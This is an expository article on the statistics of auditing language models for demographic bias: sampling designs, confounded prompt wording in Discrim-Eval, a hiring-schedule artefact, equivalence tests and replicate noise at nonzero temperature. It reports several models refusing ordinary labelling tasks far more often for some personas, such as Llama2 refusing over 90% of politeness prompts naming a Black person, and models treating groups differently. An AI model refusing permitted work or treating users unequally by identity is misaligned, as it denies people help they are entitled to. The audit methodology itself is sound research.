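
### Ten random combinations for each text

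Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had 15 personas and nine paraphrases of each question, or 135 combinations for every text. Sending all of them would have taken about 1.7 million prompts per model. Instead, they drew ten combinations at random for each text, which they describe as Monte Carlo sampling, and sent the resulting 127,010 prompts to all 16 models.

The paraphrases combined three phrasings of the question with three answer formats. The open format did not restrict the answer. The second format added "Only answer with the label", and the third also included an instruction to pick one of the options.

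Random selection balances the texts and paraphrases across personas only on average, but that is good enough for large gaps. In the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 51.98% of the open prompts and almost none of the others, so a persona that happened to get more open prompts would have a higher refusal rate. With about 3,100 prompts per persona, chance differences in the share of open prompts would typically move the gap between two personas by about 0.6 percentage points. The observed refusal rates ranged from 8.26% for a man to 27.95% for a White person.

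Random selection wastes information that would help detect smaller gaps. For any two personas, only about a quarter of the texts were sent with both, often in different paraphrases, so there are few discordant prompts to count. Neither McNemar's test nor Cochran's Q can be applied to the data as they stand. Full crossing, as in the first study, allows both tests and removes the differences between texts exactly.

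Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues could have had most of this benefit without running more prompts. In the inference task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, they used 3,000 texts with ten combinations each. The same number of prompts, 30,000, would have covered 2,000 texts with all 15 personas, using one randomly chosen paraphrase per text. Each persona would still have had about 2,000 responses, but every comparison between personas would have been paired. They would have lost a third of the texts and any comparison of paraphrases within a text.

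### What the pooled regression leaves out

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ranked the influences on refusal using a measure based on how far the distribution of refusals shifts when one factor is fixed. Model choice had the most influence, followed by task, persona and paraphrase. The researchers then fitted one logistic regression to the pooled data from all models and tasks, with persona, task, paraphrase and model as separate additive effects.

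The regression has no term for individual texts, although ten combinations and 16 models produce 160 responses to each one. As in the Gemma-3 audit, leaving out differences between texts tends to pull the odds ratios toward 1. It also affects the margins of error, most seriously for the task effect. Each text belongs to only one task, but the regression treats its 160 responses as independent, which makes the task effect look more certain than it is.

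The regression also estimates a single effect for each persona across all models, so it averages effects that run in opposite directions. In the offensiveness task, Llama2-7B refused less often for a non-binary person (51.80%) than for a woman (67.49%), while Gemma2-9B refused more often (15.70% against 5.34%). The same problem affects the answer format. In the politeness task, adding "Only answer with the label" raised Llama2-13B's refusal rate from 22.00% to 43.33% but cut Qwen1.5-32B's from 35.42% to 0.04%. Such cancellation partly explains the paraphrase's low rank.

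Even so, the persona coefficients are not small. Changing the persona from an atheist to a Black person has a coefficient of 2.62, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 14. Changing the task from inference to politeness has a coefficient of 2.06, which multiplies the odds by about 8.

### Small on average, large in some models

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude in their preprint that "persona effects have been overestimated" and might be due to other factors. Their strongest evidence is that refusals depend so much on the model and task that earlier researchers could have gotten very different results with other models or tasks. The average refusal rate was more than ten times as high for the offensiveness task as for the inference task, and half of the models refused less than 1% of all their prompts.

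That is a good reason not to generalize from one model to another, but it doesn't show that anyone overestimated the effect in the model they studied. A paired audit of one model on one task holds both constant, so neither can explain a gap between personas.

The published rates let readers check how much the pooling matters. For a yes-or-no outcome with overall rate p, a factor's share of the variance is the variance of the rates across its settings, divided by p(1 − p). Over all models and tasks, the model accounts for about 30% of the variance, the task for 4%, the persona for 1.2% and the answer format for 0.6%, the same ranking that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found. In the politeness task, the four models with the most refusals differ greatly from this overall pattern.

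| Model | Average refusal rate | Lowest persona | Highest persona | Variance due to persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 35.7% | 8.0% (man) | 92.3% (Black) | 34% |
| Llama2-7B | 30.1% | 4.6% (atheist) | 93.3% (Black) | 34% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 11.9% | 0.3% (man) | 25.4% (non-binary) | 7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 7.7% | 0.0% (man, woman, able-bodied) | 25.7% (Black) | 8% |

The persona accounts for 7% to 34% of the variance in these models, compared with 1.2% in the pooled data. Even where the percentage is lower, refusal rates differ widely between personas. Almost all refusals by Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B came in the open format, which made up a third of the prompts. In that format, Gemma2-9B must have refused roughly 77% of the time for a Black person, and it never refused for a man.

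A small share of variance is a poor guide to fairness when refusals are uncommon. If a model refuses one group 5% of the time and an equally large group 15% of the time, group membership accounts for less than 3% of the variance, even though the second group gets three times as many refusals.

The effects were smaller in the offensiveness task for models that refused nearly everything. Llama2-13B's refusal rates there ranged from 73% to 98%, which left little room for differences. In the politeness task, naming either race seems to have prompted refusals, so the gaps in the table are not mainly between Black and White personas. Llama2-13B also refused 84.1% of the time for a White person, and Gemma2-9B refused 16.2% of the time. The rates for Black and White personas differed by a further 8 to 10 points.

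Some of these refusals may be reasonable objections to the question. If a prompt asks whether a Black person would classify a text as offensive, a model might reply that it is not appropriate to assume so. The researchers' search counted such replies as refusals, along with any response beginning "No,", which could be an answer to the question. They did not have people check the results. Such replies would also help explain why Gemma2-9B refused 13.18% of the offensiveness prompts with a persona and only about 0.03% without one, since the version without a persona simply asks for a label.

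Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues dropped the claim about overestimation from the abstract of the version they published in November 2025. They write there that personas matter less as models become more capable, and that certain personas increase false refusals in some models. The data support the new abstract better, although Gemma2 refused more than the original Gemma models.

*Behavioral Coherence* (2025), another survey experiment, found the same uneven pattern. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model to refuse any of the 627 personas. Over three runs, it refused at least once for 75.0% of the personas whose race was "Other" and 8.1% of the White ones. Refusals were also strongly related to the personas' education, age and religiosity, so the racial gap may partly reflect those attributes.

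A model that no longer refuses can still respond differently to personas. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues recorded no refusals by Llama3.2-3B in the politeness task. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) used the same model and the same source of politeness ratings, and measured how well the model's ratings agreed with those of human annotators. Adding the annotator's race to the prompt lowered agreement from 0.349 to 0.252, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

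## Two audits in which the compared groups saw different prompts

Sending every prompt under every condition keeps a comparison fair only if the prompts are identical apart from the identity being tested. In one widely used dataset, a language model that filled in each person's race, gender and age also changed other words. In another audit, a scheduling error gave Black names weaker job applications than White names. Both cases concern decisions about a person described in the prompt, rather than refusals or the treatment of users, but the same errors could occur in an audit of refusals.

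### 9,450 prompts that differed in more than demographics

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues built the Discrim-Eval dataset at Anthropic to test the company's Claude 2.0 model (*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, 2023). It has 70 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about someone, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario is a template with blanks for age, race and gender. Filling them with every combination of nine ages, five races and three genders gives 135 versions of each scenario, or 9,450 prompts in total. Claude 2.0 leaned more strongly toward "yes" for women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and less strongly for older people.

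Tamkin and colleagues had a language model fill in the demographic details in their prompts, with an instruction to "Fix any minor issues with grammar or flow". Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that the resulting prompts often differed in more than those details. They sorted the prompts into 1,890 groups of five that shared a scenario, gender and age. The five texts should have been identical once the race term was removed and "a" and "an" were corrected, but they still differed in 1,729 groups (91.5%). The same check for age found differences in 1,034 of 1,050 groups of nine (98.5%).

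These percentages show how many groups contained any difference between texts, even one missing space, so they do not measure how much the texts differed. Larger groups also have more chances to contain a difference. If each of the other texts in a group had an independent 54% chance of matching the first, 91.5% of groups of five would contain a difference, compared with 99.3% of groups of nine. The higher figure for age therefore does not show that age altered the texts more than race did.

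Some of the differences could matter to a decision. In a scenario about military enlistment, the texts describe 60-year-old recruits in these words:

| Description | Recruits described this way |
|---|---|
| "young" | Black women, Hispanic women, White non-binary people |
| "not young" | Black non-binary people |
| "not traditionally young" | Asian men |
| "older" | Asian women, Asian and Hispanic non-binary people, all Native American recruits |
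| "old" | White men, Hispanic men |
| "elderly" | White women, Black men |

Other differences are errors. In a scenario about a documentary prize, the text for a 30-year-old White man has no typos, while the text for a 30-year-old Native American woman has five. The leftover placeholder "a(n)" appears in 27% of prompts about men, 33% of those about women and 47% of those about non-binary people.

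Tamkin and colleagues had people rate 135 of the prompts, from 29 of the 70 scenarios, on whether they were well written and sensible. The average score was 4.76 out of 5. But scores for individual prompts don't measure differences between versions, such as a recruit who is "young" in one and "elderly" in another.

### When different wording biases the result

A simple equation helps to separate harmful differences from harmless ones. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark of decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients, write a model's score for a person as

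score = μ + α_s + β_g + ε

where μ is the overall average, α_s is the effect of profile s, β_g is the effect of group g, and ε is replicate noise. If groups A and B have the same profiles, α_s cancels when the auditor subtracts one average from the other. If their texts differ, the expected gap is

(β_A − β_B) + (average α of A's texts − average α of B's texts)

Wording differences unrelated to the group make the second bracket positive or negative by chance, and their effect shrinks as the number of texts grows. In Discrim-Eval, the comparison of Black and White people rests on 1,890 pairs of texts. Suppose these differences typically shifted the log-odds of "yes" by 0.5 in each text, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 62%. If the shifts were independent, they would typically change the overall racial gap by only 0.016. Within one scenario, which has 27 pairs, they would change it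 by about 0.14.

If prompt wording varies with the group, it biases the result, and adding scenarios does not remove that bias. Christian and Mazor point out that the model that filled in the templates knew the person's race. Its own biases could have affected the text, and an auditor would then attribute those biases to the model under test.

For race, the prompt differences in the published examples look more like noise. No race comes out consistently younger in the table of recruits, although the table covers only one scenario at one age. The differences for gender are systematic. Besides the "a(n)" errors, pronouns change partway through about a quarter of the prompts about women and men, but only 0.3% of those about non-binary people, by a language model's count. It is unclear whether these errors affect decisions, but they make the result for non-binary people less certain.

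The original regression had an effect for each scenario and terms for how the demographic gaps varied between scenarios, but no term for differences in wording between versions. Accidental wording differences therefore went into the residual error and properly widened the margins of error, while systematic ones went into the demographic effects. Tamkin and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite the templates in six other styles, including a bulleted list and an emotional plea, and the gaps mostly kept their direction. Since the new templates also had blanks to fill, this is good evidence against a one-time accident of wording, but weaker evidence against a consistent tendency of the model that filled them.

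Christian and Mazor instead wrote one fixed text per scenario and used a program to insert the race, gender and matching pronouns. They dropped age, the non-binary and Native American categories, and five scenarios. In two of those scenarios, "yes" was bad for the person, such as when the question was whether to suspend their account. The remaining 65 scenarios gave 520 prompts. Race and gender still affected the responses of both models they tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and both favored Black people.

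The racial result therefore has the same direction with clean text as it did originally. But Christian and Mazor did not test Claude 2.0, so their results cannot show how much the wording distorted the original estimates. Running one model on both versions of the prompts would show this.

### How a schedule tied names to applications

In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, the wording of each application stayed the same whatever the applicant's name. For hiring, they combined 12 applications with 40 names, ten for each of four racial groups. Their main rating experiment used all 480 combinations, so every group had the same applications. To test whether the instruction's phrasing mattered, they also wrote two paraphrases of it and sent each with only 120 of the combinations. In this smaller sample, the models seemed to rate Black applicants well below White ones, although the main experiment had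 shown a slight advantage for Black applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran traced the problem to their schedule, which shared a common factor with the number of applications. A simple schedule with 12 applications and 40 names has the same fault. Request 1 pairs application 1 with name 1, request 2 pairs application 2 with name 2, and each list starts again when it runs out. Application 1 comes up in requests 1, 13, 25 and so on. Because 12 and 40 are both multiples of 4, it is paired with only ten names (1, 5, 9, 13 and so on). After 120 requests both lists start again together, so further requests would only repeat the same combinations.

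Suppose that the first ten names are White and the next ten are Black. Application 1 then gets three White names (1, 5 and 9) and two Black ones (13 and 17), while application 3 gets two White names (3 and 7) and three Black ones (11, 15 and 19). Six applications follow each pattern. Suppose also that the six with more White names are stronger, and that the model rates each of them 4 and each of the others 2, regardless of the applicant's name.

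| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with stronger applications (rated 4) | 18 | 12 |
| Requests with weaker applications (rated 2) | 12 | 18 |
| Average rating | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The model ignores names entirely, yet Black applicants average 0.4 points less. Vohra and Ravikiran's actual figures are similar.

| | Original instruction | First paraphrase | Second paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
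| Average rating, Black names | 3.20 | 3.01 | 3.05 |
| Average rating, White names | 3.15 | 3.43 | 3.48 |
| Gap | +0.05 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
| Gap due to the applications | 0.00 | −0.43 | −0.44 |

The last row compares the quality of the applications each group received, measured by their ratings under the original instruction. Subtracting it from the row above leaves a gap of about +0.01 for both paraphrases.

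The paper reports a contrast of −0.32 for the first paraphrase and +0.01 for the second, although the raw gaps are almost the same. The −0.32 matches the raw gap of −0.42 divided by the standard deviation of 1.33, so the first calculation seems not to have adjusted for the application, while the second did.

Vohra and Ravikiran then compared the groups on applications that both had received. The first paraphrase changed the gap between Black and White names by −0.01 (95% interval −0.07 to +0.06), and the second changed it by −0.02. In a new sample they drew, where every application had the same number of names from each group, the changes were +0.01 and −0.01. Although −0.32 is a gap and −0.01 is a change in a gap, the conclusion still holds because the gap under the original instruction was itself close to zero.

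### When a null result counts as evidence

The audit was mainly meant to test a finding about requests for charity. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models assess such requests under different names. When the models rated one request at a time on a five-point scale, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White ones. When they ranked several requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than White ones.

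Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. The five models they tested, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants four at a time. They did not measure refusals as an outcome, and any refusal that persisted after one retry would be among the 0.4% of responses they could not read as an answer.

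None of the 36 planned contrasts was significant after correction for multiple testing, but that alone is weak evidence of equal treatment. In lending, Black names received ratings 0.045 points higher than White names (95% interval 0.016 to 0.074). As a single test, this difference would have a p-value of about 0.002, while a lone result among 36 tests needs a p-value below 0.0014 to be significant after correction.

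As Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains, a nonsignificant result may only mean that the study had too little data. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor chooses a margin Δ, the smallest gap that would matter, and tries to reject both a true gap of Δ or more and a true gap of −Δ or less. The two test statistics are

(gap − Δ) / SE and (gap + Δ) / SE

where SE is the standard error. In a large sample, if the first is below −1.645 and the second above 1.645, the auditor can conclude at the 5% level that the gap lies within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% interval falls between −Δ and Δ.

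Vohra and Ravikiran set their equivalence margins in advance at Lukk's two effects, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 positions. For ratings in hiring, the gap between Black and White names was 0.047 points, with a standard error of 0.023. The two one-sided test statistics are −1.87 and 5.96, so the gap passes the equivalence test. The 95% interval, 0.002 to 0.092, also excludes zero before correction. Lakens notes that a result can differ from zero and still fall within the equivalence margins. Here, the models may favor Black names slightly, but probably by less than 0.09 points.

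The first 150 sets of applicants were too few for a conclusive test of hiring rankings (p = 0.33). Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 sets, and the combined data ruled out gaps of more than 0.052 positions (p = 0.013). They decided to collect more data after seeing the first estimate, which can make a false positive more likely. But the new sets also pass the test on their own, with a gap of 0.005 and a standard error of about 0.030, which give test statistics of about −2.1 and 2.4.

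The equivalence results do not rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions in lending or triage, where the rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively. The ranking margin comes from an effect for Asian claimants, but the hiring test compares Black and White names. Both margins are published effects, and neither was chosen as a gap small enough to be harmless.

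The data also do not show that the rating effect is smaller in hiring than in charity. Lukk's estimate for charity has a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.14, which overlaps the hiring interval. The two estimates differ by 0.043 points, with a standard error of about 0.033. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's materials on their five models, both effects were in the published direction, but their intervals included zero.

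The hiring decisions are the outcome most like a refusal rate because they are yes or no. Black applicants' approval rate was 0.2 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.5 lower to 0.2 higher. This interval is narrow, although Vohra and Ravikiran set no margin for the difference.

They also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them.

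| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the analysis could not distinguish the two smallest from zero, and those are the closest to the effects in dispute. The interval for 0.25 is less than half as wide as the others, which is odd given that they all come from the same data, but it would exclude zero even if it were as wide as the others.

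Planted disparities test the analysis, not the model. They cannot show whether the models associated the names with race, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure. In an audit of refusals, the auditor could recode a random 2% of the answers in one condition as refusals and see whether the test detects the difference. This check would not reveal an unbalanced sample. In the invented hiring example, adding 0.4 points to every Black applicant's rating would produce a gap of zero whether the original gap came from an unbalanced sample or from a real penalty of 0.4.

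### Checks on the prompts

An auditor can look for such imbalances with a program that replaces the identity cue in every prompt with the same marker, corrects articles and pronouns where needed, and compares all versions of each base prompt. If differences remain, the auditor should count them by condition, because differences concentrated in one group are more likely to bias the comparison than scattered ones. Preventing the differences is easier than finding them if a program fills fixed templates. Christian and Mazor estimate that one person can read 70 templates in under two hours, while few research teams could read 9,450 prompts.

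The auditor should also count the usable responses for every combination of base prompt and condition. In the invented schedule, the auditor would have found three White names and two Black ones for some applications, and the reverse for others. The auditor should repeat the count for every subsample and after removing failed responses, because either step can unbalance an otherwise balanced design.

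Vohra and Ravikiran's models gave tied ranks whenever the four applications were identical, so only rankings of applications that differed in quality were useful. Across the full set, each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each list position, but a subset might not have that balance. An imbalance in list position could distort the comparison between races, because applicants listed first gained 0.11 positions in the ranking.

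Finally, the auditor can recompute the gap using only base prompts that have responses under every condition. For each prompt, the auditor averages the responses within each condition and subtracts one condition's average from the other's. The recomputed gap is the average of these differences, with each prompt weighted equally. In the invented example, the difference is zero for every application. If the recomputed gap is very different from the original, the mix of prompts probably produced part of the original gap, although the effect of identity may also differ on the prompts left out.

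If the auditor has also sent the base prompts without an identity cue, they can compare the average refusal rates for each group's uncued prompts to see roughly how large a gap the prompts alone would create. If the groups share no base prompts, the safest remedy is to send the missing combinations of prompt and cue.

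## The New York housing audit and the noise of repeated runs

A model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, even when every group gets identical prompts in equal numbers. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, measured this replicate noise in an audit of housing recommendations and found almost no difference between renters with different identity cues. These null results are stronger than Lo claims, but Lo also set aside one clear difference for a poor reason, that single runs were noisy.

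### The same listings for every renter

Lo wrote 150 requests from imaginary renters in New York, each with a maximum rent, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. Each request came with a list of 120 real apartments, of which 40 met all three limits and 80 broke exactly one. The model had to pick the best five. Each request had four versions. The neutral version had no name, one ended with a White-sounding name, one ended with a Black-sounding name, and one mentioned a voucher that covered part of the rent. The names came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study. The rest of the request, the apartments and their order stayed the same, and Lo ran each version three times.

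OpenAI's inexpensive gpt-5.6-luna received all 150 scenarios, while its larger gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-opus-5 received 60 each. The 48 planned contrasts compare each of the three cues with the neutral request on four outcomes. Of these, 36 involve Luna, because Lo presented the task to it in three ways, and the other 12 involve Claude. One outcome was the rent gap, the difference in median rent between the suitable apartments the model picked and the five best ones on the list.

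After correction for multiple testing, only one of the 48 contrasts was significant. None of the contrasts compares the two groups of names directly, but the estimates for the simplest version of the task imply that the two groups' rent gaps differ by only $2.50 a month on luna and about $1 on Claude. Lo points out that because the models could only choose from a fixed list, the results do not conflict with earlier studies in which models chose the neighborhoods themselves and steered users by race.

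Lo found no refusals in any condition, but searched only the responses that contained a readable list of picks. An outright refusal would have contained no list, so Lo would have discarded it with the other unreadable responses, which made up 3.1% of the total. On luna, the unreadable share was highest for the neutral request (4.7%) and lowest for Black-sounding names (2.4%). This does not suggest hidden refusals aimed at renters with an identity cue, though counting the refusals among the discarded responses would show whether there were any.

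### Shuffling the labels

Lo tested each contrast with a randomization test. For the voucher, Lo averaged the three runs of each scenario in each condition and subtracted the neutral average from the voucher average. If the voucher makes no difference, the two labels are interchangeable. Lo therefore swapped the labels at random within each scenario, which reverses the sign of that scenario's difference when they are swapped, and recomputed the average difference over all scenarios. Lo repeated this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

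Suppose five scenarios give differences of −$40, −$30, −$20, −$10 and +$10, an average of −$18. There are 32 ways to assign the signs, and 6 of them give an average of at least $18 in either direction, so p is 6/32, or 0.19.

With one run per condition and a yes-or-no outcome, only discordant prompts have a nonzero difference. Shuffling the labels then amounts to tossing a coin for each discordant prompt, as in the exact version of McNemar's test. The randomization test also works for dollar amounts and for refusal rates averaged over several runs. Each scenario counts once however often the auditor repeats it, so Lo rightly gives the sample size as 150 scenarios rather than thousands of responses.

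The results for the rent gap, using the simplest version of the task for luna, were as follows.

| Cue, compared with the neutral request | Luna | p | Claude | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name | +$5.32 | 0.69 | −$9.08 | 0.39 |
| Black-sounding name | +$7.82 | 0.53 | −$10.22 | 0.49 |
| Voucher | −$17.48 | 0.25 | −$27.60 | 0.0007 |

Lo writes that the luna audit could rule out only effects larger than about $350 a month and would have missed one of $50. The p-values imply much better precision, with standard errors of about $13 to $15. The $350 figure is probably the range that contains most of the differences for individual scenarios. The margin of error for their average is about 12 times smaller (√150), or roughly $29. With a standard error of $15, the test would detect a true effect of $50 about nine times in ten. All six estimates in the table would also pass an equivalence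 test with a margin of $50, which Lo uses for a different question in the same paper.

### A rule that ignores the number of scenarios

The exception among the 48 contrasts is that Claude recommended cheaper apartments to renters who mentioned a voucher. Lo corrected for three contrasts at a time, which gives p = 0.002. Correcting for all 48, by multiplying the uncorrected p-value by 48, still gives p = 0.034.

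Lo still does not report Claude's rent gap as a finding, because of a rule in a draft written before the audit. Under that rule, Lo does not report an effect as systematic bias, whatever its p-value, if the variance between repeated runs is larger than the variance between conditions. For the rent gap, the variance was 6,509 between runs and 253 between conditions. Lo explains that random sampling can create disparities that are only noise. Lo deserves credit for following the rule even though it removed the audit's one positive result.

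But the p-value already takes this noise into account. Noisy runs make the differences between conditions vary more from scenario to scenario, which also spreads out the shuffled averages. The rule compares the effect with the noise in a single run, when what matters is the noise in an average of many runs. One run of Claude has a standard deviation of √6,509, or $81. Each condition's average comes from 60 × 3 = 180 runs, so replicate noise gives the difference between two conditions a standard error of

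sqrt( 2 × 6,509 / 180 ) = $8.50

The voucher effect is 3.2 times as large. The p-value of 0.0007 implies a standard error of about $8.10, so replicate noise accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in this estimate, and the test already includes that noise.

Adding scenarios would not help an effect pass the rule. For luna, the published variance between conditions matches the variance of the four conditions' average rent gaps. If only the voucher has an effect, of d dollars a month, that variance is d²/4. To exceed the variance between runs, d would have to be more than $161 on Claude, where the variance between runs was 6,509, and more than $380 on luna, where it was 36,132. A $150 effect on Claude would therefore fail the rule even if it were measured in a million scenarios.

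Lo gives two better reasons for not treating the voucher effect as bias. When renters put rent first, Claude's picks cost roughly $700 a month more than the cheapest suitable apartments, and the voucher effect is small by comparison. Cheaper recommendations may also be a sensible response to a voucher. Both reasons suggest that the effect is harmless, but neither makes it less likely to be real. Lo could have screened out trivial effects by setting a minimum size in dollars.

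For comparison, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages, and scored where each passage fell between the same model's arguments for and against. About 88% of the variance was between passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic, and only about 7% came from the language. Under a rule like Lo's, the study could not have reported an effect of language. Yet the effect appeared in every model, and the average pattern of ten models correlated with that of the eleventh at a mean of 0.61. The noise in this study came mainly from differently worded prompts rather than repeated runs, but averaging reduces both.

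### Refusals that change when the input does not

Refusals can also vary a lot between repeated runs. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Llama-3.1-8B answered a survey about abortion stigma as each of 627 personas, in three runs that differed only in the random seed. The model refused to answer as 52 personas in the first run, 64 in the second and 55 in the third. Of the 107 personas it refused at least once, it refused 60 in only one run, 30 in two and 17 in all three.

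| Refusals in three runs | Personas |
|---|---|
| 0 | 520 |
| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 17 |

For 90 personas, the outcome varied across runs of the same input. The temperature was only 0.1, low enough to make a model's choice of words nearly predictable. The overall refusal rate stayed between 8.3% and 10.2%, but any two runs gave different outcomes for an average of 60 personas. An auditor who mistook two of these runs for two identity conditions would have counted those 60 as discordant prompts.

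McNemar's test would not have found a significant difference between the runs. Even for the two that differ most, with 64 and 52 refusals, z is about 12 / √60, or 1.5, assuming they had the average number of disagreements.

The number of runs can also affect the reported refusal rate. *Behavioral Coherence* gives demographic refusal rates as the share of personas that the model refused at least once, which is 17.1% overall. The average rate per run is 9.1%. The share refused at least once would keep rising with more runs, so it cannot be compared with the rate from an audit that used a different number of runs.

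Other models' responses also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested refusals with five seeds and found that at temperature 1.0, results varied across seeds for 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model.

An auditor can check whether a method reports this noise as an effect by comparing a condition with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took two samples from each of 40 model configurations and compared them as if they came from different models. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons on questions about self-interest, the number expected by chance, and in none of the comparisons on harmful requests.

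### How chance produces mixed prompts

The more conditions an audit has, the more mixed prompts chance alone will produce. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability p, whoever sends it, and the auditor sends it once in each of K conditions. The model refuses it every time with probability p^K and answers it every time with probability (1 − p)^K. In every other case the prompt is mixed, so

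chance of a mixed prompt = 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

For p = 0.1 and six conditions, this is 1 − 0.000001 − 0.531, or 47%.

| Probability of refusal | 2 conditions | 6 conditions | 15 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 14% |
| 5% | 10% | 26% | 54% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | more than 99.9% |

The number of mixed prompts, such as the 706 in the Gemma-3 audit, is therefore not evidence of bias. Neither is intra-prompt variance, the variation in the response to one base prompt across conditions, because it includes replicate noise as well as any effect of identity. An auditor with six conditions could estimate how much noise contributes by running one condition six times and counting the prompts with inconsistent outcomes.

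McNemar's test remains valid because chance flips add about equally to both counts of discordant prompts. If the model refuses a prompt with probability p under both conditions, the chance that it refuses only under the first is p(1 − p), the same as the chance that it refuses only under the second.

Noise between repeated runs makes real effects harder to detect. If identity produces 30 discordant prompts in one direction and 10 in the other, z is 20 / √40, or about 3.2. If noise adds another 30 in each direction, the counts become 60 and 40. The difference is still 20, but z falls to 20 / √100, or 2.0.

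### More prompts or more runs

An auditor can reduce this noise by adding prompts or by repeating each one. For n prompts with r runs in each of two conditions, the variance of the average paired difference is

variance = D²/n + 2R²/(nr)

The first part comes from differences between prompts, and D is the standard deviation of the identity cue's true effect across them. That effect may be large on some requests and zero on others. The second part comes from noise between repeated runs of the same prompt, and R² is the average variance of that noise. Extra runs reduce only the second part, while extra prompts reduce both.

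The Llama data give a realistic value for R². Two runs with the same refusal probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the replicate variance. Pairs of runs disagreed about 60 of 627 personas, or 9.6%, so R² is about 0.048. If the effect of identity has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across prompts, D² is 0.01 and the standard errors are as follows.

| Prompts | Runs per condition | Total requests | Standard error (points) |
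|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 600 | 1.9 |
| 300 | 3 | 1,800 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 10 | 6,000 | 0.81 |
| 300 | 30 | 18,000 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 6,000 | 0.65 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 0.59 |

With 6,000 requests, the auditor gets the smallest standard error by sending 3,000 different prompts once per condition. Sending 300 prompts ten times per condition gives a standard error more than a third larger. With those 300 prompts, more runs cannot bring it below 0.58 points, because they do not reduce the D²/n term.

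Repeating prompts makes sense when new ones are expensive to write and check. If preparing a prompt costs as much as w requests, minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives

best number of runs = (R/D) × sqrt(w)

In this example, R/D is about 2.2. If a prompt costs as much as ten requests, the auditor should run each prompt about seven times per condition. A small pilot with two runs per condition is enough to estimate R and D.

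More runs are also worthwhile if the auditor wants to draw conclusions only about the prompts in the audit. As Wang points out, the choice of questions then adds no uncertainty. The D²/n term drops out, and only replicate noise remains. But few auditors want conclusions that apply only to one set of 300 requests.

Miller introduced this advice to model evaluation in 2024, with a more general version of the formula. He recommends repeating questions until replicate noise is small compared with the variation between questions, then calculating the standard error from each question's average, because treating every run as a separate question would overstate the precision. In one of his examples, going from one run to ten on 198 questions reduces the smallest difference between two models that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. His assumptions actually imply a reduction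 from 12.9 to 6.8, because the variance he gives as 1/9 should be 1/12, but the example still shows the benefit of repeated runs.

Later work supports spending more of the budget on questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways to spend a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then new wordings of the instructions. On a safety benchmark with 141 items, variation between repeated runs was large for individual items but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score.

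The choice of model to judge the responses was the largest source of variance on that benchmark, at 43.8%. This choice matters less in a paired audit, unless the judge is stricter with some groups' responses than with others'. In Kaplan's comparisons, inconsistent scoring accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so Kaplan also concludes that adding questions would improve precision more than using a better scorer.

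Messing warns against basing margins of error only on repeated runs, as several AI benchmarks do. Such margins treat the questions as fixed, so they omit D²/n and are too narrow for claims that go beyond those questions. For an audit with 300 prompts and 30 runs, the margin would use a standard error of 0.33 points, half the correct 0.66.

### Why temperature 0 is not a solution

In theory, setting the temperature to 0 should remove replicate noise. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at temperature 0 it always chooses the most probable one, so the same input should always give the same output.

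Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order of operations can matter. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the hardware or with the other requests it handles at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

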